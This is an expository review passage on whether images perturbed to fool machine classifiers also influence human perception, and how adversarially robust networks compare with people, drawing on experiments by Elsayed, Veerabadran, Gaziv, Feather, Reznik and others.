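Perturbations made for machines do change what people see, but very slightly. In the main test of faint perturbations, people saw two nearly identical photographs and chose the one that looked more like some object, such as a cat. They picked the photograph altered to make networks answer "cat" on about 52% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. A network that was not used to make the alterations gave answers that matched them on 85.3% of trials.

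These experiments ask for people's own judgement instead of a guess about a machine, so a perturbation can sway people without their noticing it. However, in the larger set of experiments, the researchers told people to use their own perceptual judgement but added that they would compare the answers with a machine's on the same task. So a few people may have looked for signs of tampering, although the smallest perturbations gave them very little to find.

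### A glimpse of a cat

Elsayed and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2018, with 38 people in a dimly lit room. On each trial, a photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns that cut short further processing of the image. People then pressed one of two buttons to classify the photograph as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage, depending on the session.

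Elsayed and colleagues kept the exposure short for two reasons. People make mistakes with such brief exposures even when the photographs are unaltered, so a weak influence can show up in their accuracy. The researchers also thought that a glimpse would leave little time for signals to travel back from later stages of the visual system to earlier ones, which would make human vision more like a network that passes information in only one direction.

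The perturbations had an epsilon of 32/255, large enough for people to notice on the screen. For the main comparison, Elsayed and colleagues kept a picture only if it fooled all ten networks used to make it. Across the experiment, the attacks also succeeded against two other networks 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the objects and the type of trial.

Any visible noise makes a photograph harder to recognize, so a rise in human errors would prove little by itself. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. Flipping preserved the perturbation's strength and texture, but its parts no longer lined up with the parts of the object. The flipped version changed the two other networks' answers in at most 1.5% of cases. If noise alone were confusing people, they should have made about as many mistakes with the flipped version as with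 the upright one.

Participants made more mistakes with the upright perturbation. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and found a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points. Not everyone showed the effect. Counting each person once for every pair of objects they judged, accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of 91 cases, where chance alone would give about half.

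The upright perturbation could still do more damage than the flipped one without suggesting any particular object, for example by covering a cat's whiskers that the flipped version leaves clear. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included trials in which neither answer was right. A person choosing between cat and dog might see an aeroplane altered so that networks would call it a dog, this time with an epsilon of 40/255. Hiding parts of an aeroplane gives people no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat", yet they chose the target class more than half the time for all three pairs of objects. This bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, the pair with the least certain rise in errors, though that pair also had the fewest participants.

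Damage to the images still probably explains some of the errors. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with control images. The researchers concede that the perturbations may have hidden something people needed to identify the animals.

Evidence also counts against the idea that people see more like a network when they only glimpse an image. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, showed people noisy or blurred photographs for between 8 and 267 milliseconds and compared their mistakes with those of ten networks. The overlap between people's and networks' mistakes never exceeded 0.4, the level already known from longer exposures, on a scale where zero is the overlap expected by chance and one is complete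 overlap. None of the photographs was adversarial, but the result suggests that brief viewing was useful in 2018 mainly because it made people less accurate.

### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2018 study, present that study's data as their Experiment 1, so Experiment 1 is not a replication. Their four new experiments had no time limit. Experiments 2 to 4 used epsilons (the maximum change to any pixel value) of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, all much smaller than in the 2018 study, and Experiment 5 used 16.

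In each of the new experiments, people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named object. Because both versions show the same thing, such as an omelette, recognizing it doesn't help people choose, so even a weak influence from the perturbation can decide the answer. Each person made 96 such choices, plus eight easy ones to identify people who weren't paying attention.

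The percentages below are 95% confidence intervals. For Experiments 2 to 4 they average over the four perturbation sizes.

| Experiment | The two versions of a photograph | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat altered to raise the networks' "cat" score, and the same cat altered to lower it | 389 | 53–55% followed the perturbation |
| 3 | An image altered towards a wrong object, and the same image with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 55–57% followed the perturbation |
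| 4 | An image altered towards one wrong object, and the same image altered towards another | 389 | 55–57% followed the perturbation |
| 5 | An image altered towards a wrong object with convolutional networks, and the same image altered towards the same object with self-attention networks | 396 | 60–63% chose the self-attention version |

The question in Experiment 2 is natural because both pictures show a cat. However, raising the "cat" score might sharpen the picture and lowering the score might blur it, so people could just be choosing the sharper cat.

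Experiment 3 avoids this by comparing a perturbation with its mirror image, which contains exactly the same amount of change. But the same change can be easier to see in one position than in another, and a person with no other basis for choosing might pick the picture that looks more distorted. In a separate check, the pictures with the unmirrored perturbation did look more distorted, but Veerabadran and colleagues report that this did not explain people's choices.

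Experiment 4 is the most convincing of the three. The same pair of omelettes, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", appeared with both questions. Someone who always prefers the sharper or stranger picture would choose the same omelette both times, so their choices would match the perturbation exactly half the time. Instead, people's choices shifted with the question. However, neither omelette looks like a cat, so the question makes little sense and people may have interpreted it in different ways.

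The bias appeared for every target object in all three experiments. It grew with epsilon and was statistically reliable even at an epsilon of 2. In Experiment 4, the researchers found no sign that a few unusual pictures caused the bias, or that people responded more to conspicuous perturbations, such as texture added to a plain sky. They kept the eye-like blur from 2018 but did not detect a reliable benefit from it, which is weak evidence against the acuity argument.

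Experiment 5 compared convolutional networks with self-attention networks (vision transformers) to see whose perturbations influenced people's choices more. The self-attention networks relied somewhat more on shape. Their perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to favour the picture whose perturbation had the stronger edges. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that self-attention networks may be closer to people in how they represent images.

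People may simply prefer crisp contours, and Experiment 5 cannot exclude this explanation. Both of its pictures were perturbed toward the same object, so someone with that preference would choose the self-attention picture whether the question was about cats or trucks. In a version of Experiment 4, where such a preference would cancel out, people's choices matched the convolutional perturbations on 51.5% of trials and the self-attention ones on 52.5%, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

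### What 52% amounts to

The figures of 52% for people and 85.3% for the network come from Experiment 4, at an epsilon of 2. Correcting for guessing reduces them to 4% and about 71%. A corrected figure of 4% would result if people had responded to the perturbation on one trial in 25 and guessed on the rest.

An effect of this size is invisible in any one person. Each participant made about 24 choices at an epsilon of 2. A 52% rate predicts 12.5 choices in line with the perturbation, compared with 12 from guessing, and luck typically moves the count by about 2.4 in either direction. The number of trials needed to detect the effect is roughly

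n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48)) / 0.02]² ≈ 4,900.

Here 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real effect, and 0.02 is the size of the effect. That takes about 200 people doing 24 trials each. The experiment had 389 people and about 9,300 trials at this epsilon, enough to detect the effect. A laboratory study with 38 people doing the same number of trials each would most likely have failed to detect it.

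The calculation treats every trial as independent, which slightly overstates the strength of the evidence because many people judged the same pictures. But each experiment used about 1,500 image pairs across the four epsilons, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual pictures.

Predicting that a person will choose the "cat" version would be wrong 48% of the time. Predicting the majority choice of a large group is more reliable, because individual guesses tend to cancel out, leaving the shared bias. If the bias were equal for all pairs and people chose independently, a majority vote of 100 people would follow the perturbation about 66% of the time, and a vote of 1,000 about 90%. A majority vote would need nearly 700 people to follow it as often as the single network did.

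Even these figures come from a setup designed to bring out the effect. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants one altered picture at a time and asked what it was, the participants made relatively few errors, even at an epsilon of 16.

### Shared features or a negligible effect?

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both "exquisitely sensitive" to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024), a later account for Google DeepMind, Elsayed and Mozer add that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. They compare this with other findings in which people act on perceptual signals too weak to notice. On this view, someone sees a vase of flowers while some brain activity registers "a hint of cat".

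In Experiment 4, people chose differently between the same two pictures when the question was swapped. This is good evidence that people and networks share some sensitivity, because the result is hard to explain otherwise. But "exquisitely" describes the networks' sensitivity better than people's. The pictures that swayed a separate network most were also only slightly more likely to sway people, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.29 in Experiments 2 to 4, so what the two share accounts for a small part of how either responds.

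How the pictures were made may also have favoured agreement. For Experiments 2 to 4, the researchers searched for perturbations that would work on six networks at once and survive rotation, shifting and resizing. Perturbations made this way sometimes look meaningful to people, so participants could have been responding to a very faint picture of a cat. That would be less surprising than people sharing a machine's peculiar errors.

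An experiment with perturbations from single networks fits this explanation. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine names, such as "dog", "crab" and "insect". Perturbations made with a standard ResNet-50 did not push people towards the target name, but those made with robust models had large effects. The researchers limited the overall size of a perturbation instead of the change in each pixel value. Their main limit works out at an average change of about 20/255, which is more than the maximum of 16/255 in Experiments 2 to 5.

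This is consistent with the 52%. With nine names available, a person who sees a dog answers "dog", even if they lean slightly towards "crab". The pairs in Experiment 4 remove the dog from the decision, so a slight leaning can affect the answer. But Gaziv and colleagues changed both the task and how the perturbations were made, so their result cannot show which change mattered. Repeating Experiment 4 with perturbations made for one network would separate the two effects.

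No independent group appears to have repeated the 2018 or 2023 experiments by late 2026. The *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024) concerns picture credits and missing references and does not change the results. Newer studies have mostly looked for images with larger effects on people. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) both report that changes of up to 8/255 made against hardened models sometimes altered what people saw. However, the first relied on three members of the research team and the second on informal observation.

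*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) describes a much larger experiment, with 246 people and 116,715 trials after exclusions. Its images were digits generated so that networks would be unsure or disagree about them, with the aim that people would disagree too. The experiment provides evidence that networks can help find images that are ambiguous to people, but it did not test whether a faint perturbation influences how people judge an ordinary photograph.

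Whether the effect is too small to matter depends on the use. It doesn't help predict how one person will see one picture. Veerabadran and colleagues worry more about large audiences, because software could alter pictures automatically and a weak bias can be reliable across a population. In 10,000 choices, a 52% rate would mean about 200 more in the intended direction than expected by chance. Their example is a politician's photograph altered to look more trustworthy, but they tested only resemblance to animals and objects. They also measured the bias by having people choose between two versions of the same photograph. A voter usually sees a single picture and can also consider the politician's face, party and record.

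## Do people agree with models trained to resist adversarial images?

People agree with robust models more than with ordinary ones on several tests, but the agreement breaks down on images chosen to expose differences between the models. Gaziv and colleagues used a robust network to alter photographs so that the network would classify them as a particular wrong animal. People chose the same animal from nine options about 60% of the time. When other researchers searched for images that two robust networks classified differently, people agreed with each network about half the time. That 50% follows largely from how the researchers made the images, so it doesn't by itself show that the models fail completely.

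### How adversarial training works

In ordinary training, a network classifies a labelled photograph, and a program adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error. Adversarial training adds an attack before each adjustment:

1. Take a labelled photograph, such as one of a dog.
2. Calculate which small change to the pixels would most increase the network's error, and make it.
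3. If the total change now exceeds a set limit, scale it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Adjust the weights so that the network is more likely to answer "dog" for the altered photograph.

The attack has to start afresh each time, because a perturbation that fooled the network before an adjustment may not fool it afterwards. In symbols, the training looks for weights *w* that achieve

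min over w of the average of [ max over allowed d of L(f(x + d; w), y) ],

where *x* is a photograph, *y* its correct label, *d* the perturbation, *f* the network's output and *L* its error. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. All this is expensive. Gaziv and colleagues used seven to ten attack steps per photograph, and training one network took about eight days on four high-end graphics processors.

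There was good reason to expect robust networks to be more humanlike. People still see a dog after a faint perturbation, so a network that still labels the image "dog" resembles them in at least that respect. To do so, it must presumably rely less on fine patterns that a faint change can reverse and more on larger features, such as the shape of an ear. Earlier work had also found that robust networks' internal responses to ordinary photographs were closer to recordings from the primate visual system.

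Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) explain in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* why adversarial training might not be enough to make networks agree with people. A network can fail to recognize a dog that people recognize, or it can label a picture "dog" when no person would. Adversarial training directly corrects the first kind of error for pictures close to the training photographs. It doesn't directly correct the second, because it never teaches the network that an image such as a patch of static is not a dog.

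### Small changes that people follow

The nine-name experiment by Gaziv and colleagues had 119 participants. The researchers measured the size of a perturbation by squaring the change in every pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adding up the squares and taking the square root. They concentrated on sizes up to 30, because random changes up to about that size have little effect on people's recognition. The published version of the paper, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, gives the median distance between two natural photographs as about 132.

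At a size of 30, perturbations designed only to make a robust network wrong also changed people's answers, about 90% of which no longer named the original animal. Perturbations designed to produce a particular answer succeeded with people 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. When the researchers instead blended in part of a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same limit, people's answers were unaffected, so the perturbations made using the robust network were far more efficient at changing them.

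The method also worked from other starting points. People gave the target answer 55% of the time when it started from assorted internet pictures and 70% when it started from random coloured noise. But to make the same share of errors, people needed perturbations about twice as large as a second, separately trained robust network did.

A perturbation of size 30 is easy to see, and people probably answered "cat" because it added something that looks like a cat. If so, the picture is no longer adversarial, since the person and the network give it the same label. This is still evidence of agreement, but only on pictures that the researchers made by pushing one robust network towards one answer. It doesn't show whether people would agree with the network on other pictures it labels "cat".

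### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Feather and colleagues tested more directly for pictures that only the network recognizes. They used model metamers, images that produce nearly the same activity in a network as a photograph but may look nothing like the photograph. To make one, they recorded the activity that a photograph produced at one stage of the network, then adjusted the pixels of an image of static until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. Later stages receive only that stage's output, so the network gives the metamer and the photograph the same label.

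About 20 people in each experiment then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For ten ordinary networks, people recognized fewer metamers with each successive stage. Many metamers made from those networks' last stages look like noise, and people's recognition of metamers from these stages was near chance (about 6%).

People recognized metamers from all five adversarially trained networks better than those from the ordinary network of the same design. Training on random changes of the same size did not help, so the improvement came from the adversarial changes and not simply from noisier training pictures. People still recognized the robust networks' late-stage metamers less well than the original photographs.

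More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognizable metamers. Feather and colleagues compared 25 adversarially trained networks and found that robustness correlated only weakly with how well people recognized the metamers (ρ = 0.31), and the correlation was not statistically significant. In the same study, two modified versions of AlexNet resisted attacks about equally well, but people recognized the metamers of one much better than those of the other. Adversarial training makes a network's metamers more humanlike through some effect that robustness scores don't measure.

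Other networks also did poorly at recognizing the metamers of ordinary networks, and they largely failed on the same ones as people. Much of the mismatch with people therefore seems to consist of quirks of the individual network, and adversarial training removes some of them.

### Predicting activity in the brain

Brain recordings let researchers compare people with models without relying on what people say they see. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes...*, used existing scans of four people who had each viewed the same 1,000 pictures. They fitted 14 standard networks and several robust versions of ResNet-50 to activity in brain areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. The fitted models predict how strongly each area will respond to a picture.

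The standard and robust models predicted the responses to new pictures about equally well. McNeal and Ratan Murty then searched for perturbations that would change the predictions but were too faint for people to notice. These perturbations often caused large swings in the standard models' predictions. The predicted response to a face could go from typical to the far end of the range. The robust models' predictions were much more stable.

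That stability is weak evidence of likeness to the brain, because the training was designed to produce it. The results with larger perturbations are more informative. When the researchers altered a picture to raise a robust model's prediction of activity in the face area, the picture looked more like a face, and when they altered it to lower the prediction, it looked less like one. These perturbations also tended to change the predictions of other models, especially other robust ones. Shared architecture could explain some of that overlap, since the robust models all had the same architecture and the standard ones mostly did not.

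McNeal and Ratan Murty did not scan anyone looking at the altered pictures, so the effects on the brain are predictions. But in experiments on monkeys, images made with robust networks have changed activity in the visual cortex, for example in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025).

### Setting two networks against each other

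In most of these tests, researchers change an image to suit one network and then see whether people respond in the same way. In a harder test, they find an image that two networks label differently, both with high confidence, and ask people which label is right. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) introduced this method and gave the images their name. At least one of the networks must fail to predict a person's answer, because the answer can't match both labels.

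Experimenters can use controversial stimuli without knowing the right answer in advance, which avoids a weakness of ordinary adversarial images. An experimenter who perturbs a photograph of a dog has to assume that people still see a dog, and that may be false if the perturbation is large.

Suppose network A should see a 7 and network B a 3. The simplest score for an image *x* is the smaller of two probabilities:

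c(x) = min { p_A(7 | x), p_B(3 | x) }.

If A gives "7" a probability of 0.9 and B gives "3" a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8. If B gives "3" only 0.1, the score drops to 0.1, however confident A is. So the score is high only when both networks are confident.

Golan and colleagues let a network detect several digits in one image, or none, so their full score also requires A not to see a 3 and B not to see a 7. A minimum is awkward to maximize step by step because only its smallest term counts at any moment. They replaced it with a smooth version,

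−log (e^(−a) + e^(−b) + e^(−c) + e^(−d)),

where *a* is A's raw score for 7, *b* is minus A's score for 3, *c* is B's score for 3, and *d* is minus B's score for 7. Starting from static, they changed the pixels in whichever direction raised this quantity.

The researchers first used nine digit-reading models to make 720 such images. Thirty people rated how likely each image was to contain each digit, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the models' outputs. They then repeated the experiment with 60 people and seven models that sort small colour photographs into ten categories.

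Images designed to make a robust digit model and an ordinary one disagree often contained traces of a recognizable digit, usually the one the robust model reported. But robust models did not rank first at predicting people's ratings in either experiment. The best digit model was a generative one, which learns what images of each digit look like rather than only how to tell the digits apart. The better of the two robust digit models ranked fourth. For the photographs, the two robust models ranked just behind a model that combined both kinds of learning, and the difference was not significant on the controversial images alone. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's average ratings did.

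### Four robust networks and 1,008 images

When two robust models were compared, people often saw nothing recognizable in the images. Such an image shows that both models differ from people, but not where people would place the boundary between, say, a lion and a race car. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, published in November 2026 by Reznik and colleagues, including Golan, describes an experiment designed to avoid this problem.

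They did not adjust pixels directly. They used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers and a mixture of categories into a picture resembling an ImageNet photograph. An evolutionary algorithm tried 22 settings at a time, for up to 500 rounds, and moved towards those with a lower loss:

loss = −log p_A(lion | x) − log p_B(race car | x).

If each network gives its assigned label a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.21. If A gives "lion" 99% but B gives "race car" only 1%, the loss is about 4.6. As with the earlier score, a high probability from one network cannot offset a low probability from the other.

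The four networks were two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two vision transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L, all adversarially trained with an epsilon of 4/255. They make six pairs. Reznik and colleagues used eight categories, including a frog, a golden retriever and a container ship, which gives 56 ways to assign different labels to the two networks in a pair. For each combination of pair and labels, they ran the search at least eight times and kept the three most controversial images, for a total of 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008.

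Each of 60 participants judged 168 of these images, giving ten judgements per image. Participants chose between the two networks' labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They didn't know that the labels came from machines, so the study tested what they saw rather than whether they could predict a network's answer.

| What was compared with a participant's choices | Agreement |
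|---|---|
| Majority choice of the other nine people who saw the image | 85.0–86.8% |
| Choice of one other person | 81.3% on average |
| 17 further robust models, none used to make the images | 60.7–73.2%, 67.3% on average |
| The four networks, on images made with the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| The four networks, on images made to set them against another | 48.6–51.3% |

Confusion among the participants does not explain the networks' failure on the images made using those networks. On images that all ten people labelled the same way, each network agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time. When participants said they were certain, the networks matched 48% to 53% of their choices, while the majority choice of the other people matched about 93%.

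A finer measure, which also accounted for participants' and networks' confidence, showed a weak correspondence between people and the two convolutional networks. These networks scored 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The two transformers' scores were not reliably above zero.

### What searching for disagreement does to the figures

Participants chose between two options, which were the answers of the two networks being compared. Every choice therefore agreed with one network and disagreed with the other, so the four networks' scores had to average about 50%. ResNet-101 scored 51.3%, ConvNeXt-L 50.8%, Swin-L 49.3% and ViT-B 48.6%. The average would have been the same whether all four were excellent or very poor models of human vision.

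The four networks had nearly equal scores. Reznik and colleagues simulated people making their choices according to one of the networks, with the usual variation between individuals. That network would have scored about 86%, which would have left the other three averaging about 38%. The real scores didn't show this gap, so none of the four has boundaries between these categories where people do.

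These results don't measure how often the networks and people would disagree on other pictures. Suppose two networks each gave the same answer as people on 99 out of 100 pictures from the generator. The search would skip nearly all of these pictures and return the few on which the networks differ, and people would still have to side with one network or the other. A score of 50% is therefore possible whether disagreement is rare or frequent. The planned searches yielded 991 of the 1,008 images needed, which is some evidence that such images are not very rare, but a search of thousands of candidates can find rare images too.

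The comparison between the 17 further models and individual people is fairer, since the researchers did not search for images that would mislead either group. Corrected for guessing, the models' 67.3% agreement becomes 35% and the 81.3% agreement between people becomes 63%, which is a large gap. But the images came from a search for the weak points of four robust networks, and the 17 models, which were trained similarly, may share some of them. No one searched for images that people would disagree about, so the selection may have made the gap wider than it would be on a random sample.

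The 17 models agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, no more often than they agreed with people. Dujmović and colleagues found 90% agreement among ten standard networks, but both figures depend heavily on how the researchers chose the images.

### Why the experiments with robust models differ

Gaziv and colleagues made small changes to existing pictures, so their images stayed close to natural photographs, where adversarial training constrains a network's answers. Reznik and colleagues searched a much wider range of images. They point out that the training does not directly constrain where the boundary between a lion and a race car lies among images far from any photograph. Their search also pushed every image towards two answers at once, whereas Gaziv and colleagues pushed each image towards one.

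The type of training may also matter. All four networks that Reznik and colleagues used to make images were trained with a limit on the change to each pixel, while the networks in Gaziv and colleagues' main experiment were trained with a limit on the overall size of the perturbation. When Gaziv and colleagues tried networks trained with the per-pixel limit, the effects on people were much weaker. In Golan and colleagues' digit experiment, too, the model trained with an overall limit predicted people's ratings better than the one trained with a per-pixel limit. Reznik and colleagues may therefore have tested the less humanlike kind of robust model, and they acknowledge that their results may not extend to other kinds of robustness.

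Feather et al. and Reznik et al. both found that the most robust models were not the most humanlike. Across the 17 further models, neither accuracy under attack nor accuracy on ordinary photographs was significantly related to agreement with people. Seventeen models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but robustness rankings are of little use for choosing a network that resembles human vision.

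### Half duck, half rabbit

Two other studies from 2026 compare people and networks without relying on disagreement between networks. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to blend "a duck" and "a rabbit" in different proportions. They made 300 images and showed each for half a second to 19 people, who chose between the two names. They also ran the images through eight standard ImageNet classifiers, none of them adversarially trained.

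People switched from "duck" to "rabbit" when the mixture was about 47% to 49% rabbit, depending on a setting of the generator. The classifiers switched earlier, at 36% to 46%. In a second experiment, with 20 people and blends of an elephant and a rabbit, the classifiers' switching points were again further from the middle than people's, but the difference was smaller.

The difference is modest, and the labels could explain part of it. ImageNet has no general duck category, so Hu and colleagues counted "drake" and "red-breasted merganser" as duck answers. A vague, ducklike shape may fit neither label well, which would make "rabbit" a more likely answer. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the shift comes from the classifiers' training or from the generated images.

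### Pictures that only the network can still read

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by requiring a perturbation larger than a set size that doesn't change the network's original, correct label. The photograph gradually turns into coloured noise, while a ResNet-18 trained on small colour photographs still labels it correctly with almost complete confidence.

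Borji mostly used other networks as proxies for people to test recognizability, but also ran a pilot in which five people made 260 judgements. They recognized 85% of the unaltered photographs, 63% at a medium perturbation size and 8% (one of 12) at the largest, where the network was still right every time. Participants could answer "cannot tell", and did so on 83% of the trials at the largest size. Zhou and Firestone's participants had no such option, so the 8% cannot be compared with their forced-choice scores. If Borji's participants had been forced to choose, some of their "cannot tell" answers would have been correct guesses, through luck or partial recognition.

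At the largest sizes, people did just as badly with random noise of equal strength, so the network's success is surprising but their failure is not. Adversarial training didn't remove the effect. A robust network that resisted 45% of ordinary attacks still kept its answer on all of the heavily altered images, as one would expect if the training only teaches a network to tolerate changes. People in the pilot saw only images made with the standard network, so there are no human data on the robust one.

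### No test yet with vision-language models

All the models in these experiments choose from a fixed list of labels. Many current systems are instead vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words. Hu and colleagues suggest several of them for future work. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of Zhou and Firestone's guessing task with such a model.

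Repeating the experiment with a vision-language model would need a different design, because the model can describe red stitch marks on a white background as "an abstract pattern", which leaves no strange label for people to guess. An experimenter could make the model choose from the same 48 labels as the participants. This would keep the comparison simple but prevent the model from declining to choose a label. Alternatively, people could try to predict the model's free description, but the experimenter would then have to decide how close a prediction must be to count as correct.

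## What do the results say about the gap between human and machine vision?

People and classifiers respond to some of the same colours and shapes, but classifiers also rely on patterns that people ignore or cannot see. Both sides of the dispute over adversarial images roughly accept this. They disagree about how much the overlap matters, and about whether the remaining difference is deep or mostly a product of how researchers test people and train networks.

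### Why people agree with the machine

Zhou and Firestone suggest that adversarial images share visible features with the things the classifier names. If a golden blob looks somewhat like a bagel, a person and a network can both detect the resemblance. This explanation predicts that people will prefer the machine's label even to good alternatives. It also predicts that they will do well on images that fool many networks, because the shared features would explain why the same image fools more than one.

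Dujmović and colleagues think people mostly eliminate options by colour and shape, without recognizing anything. If so, agreement should fall to about chance when every option fits the picture, as it nearly did with competitive labels.

The two explanations overlap, because elimination only helps if the picture's visible features are related to the machine's label. If AlexNet had labelled a patch of blue squares "volcano", a person who ruled out every label that didn't fit the picture would have ruled out "volcano" too. Successful elimination therefore implies some shared features. The explanations differ on whether those features point to one category or only to a group of them. For most of the patterned images, the evidence favours a group.

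Zhou and Firestone concede that people don't recognize the objects in these images. But they reply that psychologists' distinction between effortless recognition and slower reasoning has no clear counterpart in a convolutional network, so nobody can be sure that the network recognizes anything either. This is fair, but it weakens the case for similarity. If nobody knows whether the network recognizes a bagel, a matching label is poor evidence that it does so as a person would.

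### Useful features that people ignore

Neither explanation accounts for images in which people recognize nothing. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that networks rely partly on fragile features, which help classify ordinary photographs but can be reversed by a small perturbation. If so, networks should confidently label images that mean nothing to people, and often agree on the labels.

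In their framework, a feature is any number that one can compute from an image, such as how furry it looks. Suppose a network must tell dogs from cats, and let *y* be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. After shifting a feature *f* so that its average is zero, Ilyas and colleagues call it useful if

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

which means that it tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. The feature is robust if it still points the right way after the worst allowed perturbation *d*:

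average of [ min over allowed d of y · f(x + d) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A fragile feature is useful but not robust. In an invented example, ear shape has an average score of 0.8 and a fine texture has an average of 0.5, where a positive score indicates the right animal and a negative score the wrong one. Both features help with ordinary photographs. The worst perturbation lowers the score for ear shape by 0.1, to 0.7, which still indicates the right animal, but it lowers the score for the texture by 2, to −1.5, which indicates the wrong one. Ordinary training gives a network no reason to avoid the texture.

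To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They took small colour photographs, perturbed each one slightly so that an ordinary network would give it a randomly chosen label, and recorded that label as correct. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these pictures, and it classified ordinary photographs well when tested against their true labels. The visible animals in the training pictures had no relation to the labels, so the network must have learned from the perturbations, which therefore contained something that real cats also have.

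The perturbations came from a network trained on correct labels, so the new network was partly learning from the old one. The main point still holds, because anything it learned from the old network came through changes that people can hardly see.

Ilyas and colleagues also built the opposite kind of training set. They started from unrelated photographs and changed the pixels until each picture produced nearly the same activity in a robust network as a chosen training photograph did. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that resisted attacks fairly well. When they used an ordinary network instead of the robust one to make the pictures, the trained network was accurate but had almost no resistance. So the vulnerability depends on the features in the training pictures as well as on how the network learns.

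These results explain why networks agree with one another on perturbations that people cannot interpret. However, whether a feature counts as fragile depends only on the allowed perturbations, so a fragile feature can still be visible to people. The 52% result with faint perturbations suggests that people are at least slightly sensitive to such features. Ilyas and colleagues also allow that some adversarial images have other causes.

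A network may also rely on something that people could see but would not think to use. Dujmović and colleagues cite an experiment in which Malhotra and colleagues added to each training photograph a single pixel that indicated its category. The networks learned to classify by that pixel and ignored everything else in the picture. This shows that a network will ignore an object's shape if a single pixel predicts the label better. The experimenters planted the pixel, so the result doesn't show that natural photographs contain such convenient cues.

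### A newer explanation, and a third possibility

Researchers still have not agreed on what happens inside the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the cause may be how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has units by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. Overlap does little harm on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can raise many overlapping features together. To use invented figures again, suppose 50 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. If the attacker raises each by 0.1, each adds only 0.01 to "cat", but together they add 0.5.

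Gorton and Lewis tested whether overlap between features makes networks vulnerable to adversarial images, using small artificial networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more overlap were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In ResNet-18, an indirect measure of overlap was also lower in the robust versions, but Gorton and Lewis could not change the overlap to see whether vulnerability changed with it, so the evidence that overlap causes vulnerability comes from the artificial networks.

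If Gorton and Lewis are right, a perturbation towards "cat" need not contain anything catlike. It could be a mixture of unrelated features that together produce the label "cat", so people who see only noise would not be missing anything. Gorton and Lewis say the overlapping features are useful in their own right, which would reconcile their account with the mislabelled training set, where the perturbations taught a network about real cats.

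Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, criticises researchers for treating these features as either random noise or real properties of objects, when they could also be artefacts, meaning patterns that arise from the way an instrument processes a scene. For example, a lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the sun was, but there was no flare in the sky. Similarly, when Buckner cycled through a particular forest, sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. The aura predicted the forest perfectly but wasn't part of it.

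A feature that people can't see is not necessarily an artefact. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to most people. To test whether a feature is an artefact, Buckner proposes looking for it with many different methods and checking whether acting on it changes the thing it predicts.

Dujmović and colleagues' ten networks were similar in design and training, so they could easily share an artefact. Human and machine vision differ whether or not fragile features are artefacts. If they are, people lose nothing by ignoring them, and it would make sense to call the machine mistaken. It would not make sense if the features are real, because human vision would then be missing useful information.

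### Looking like a bagel and looking to be one

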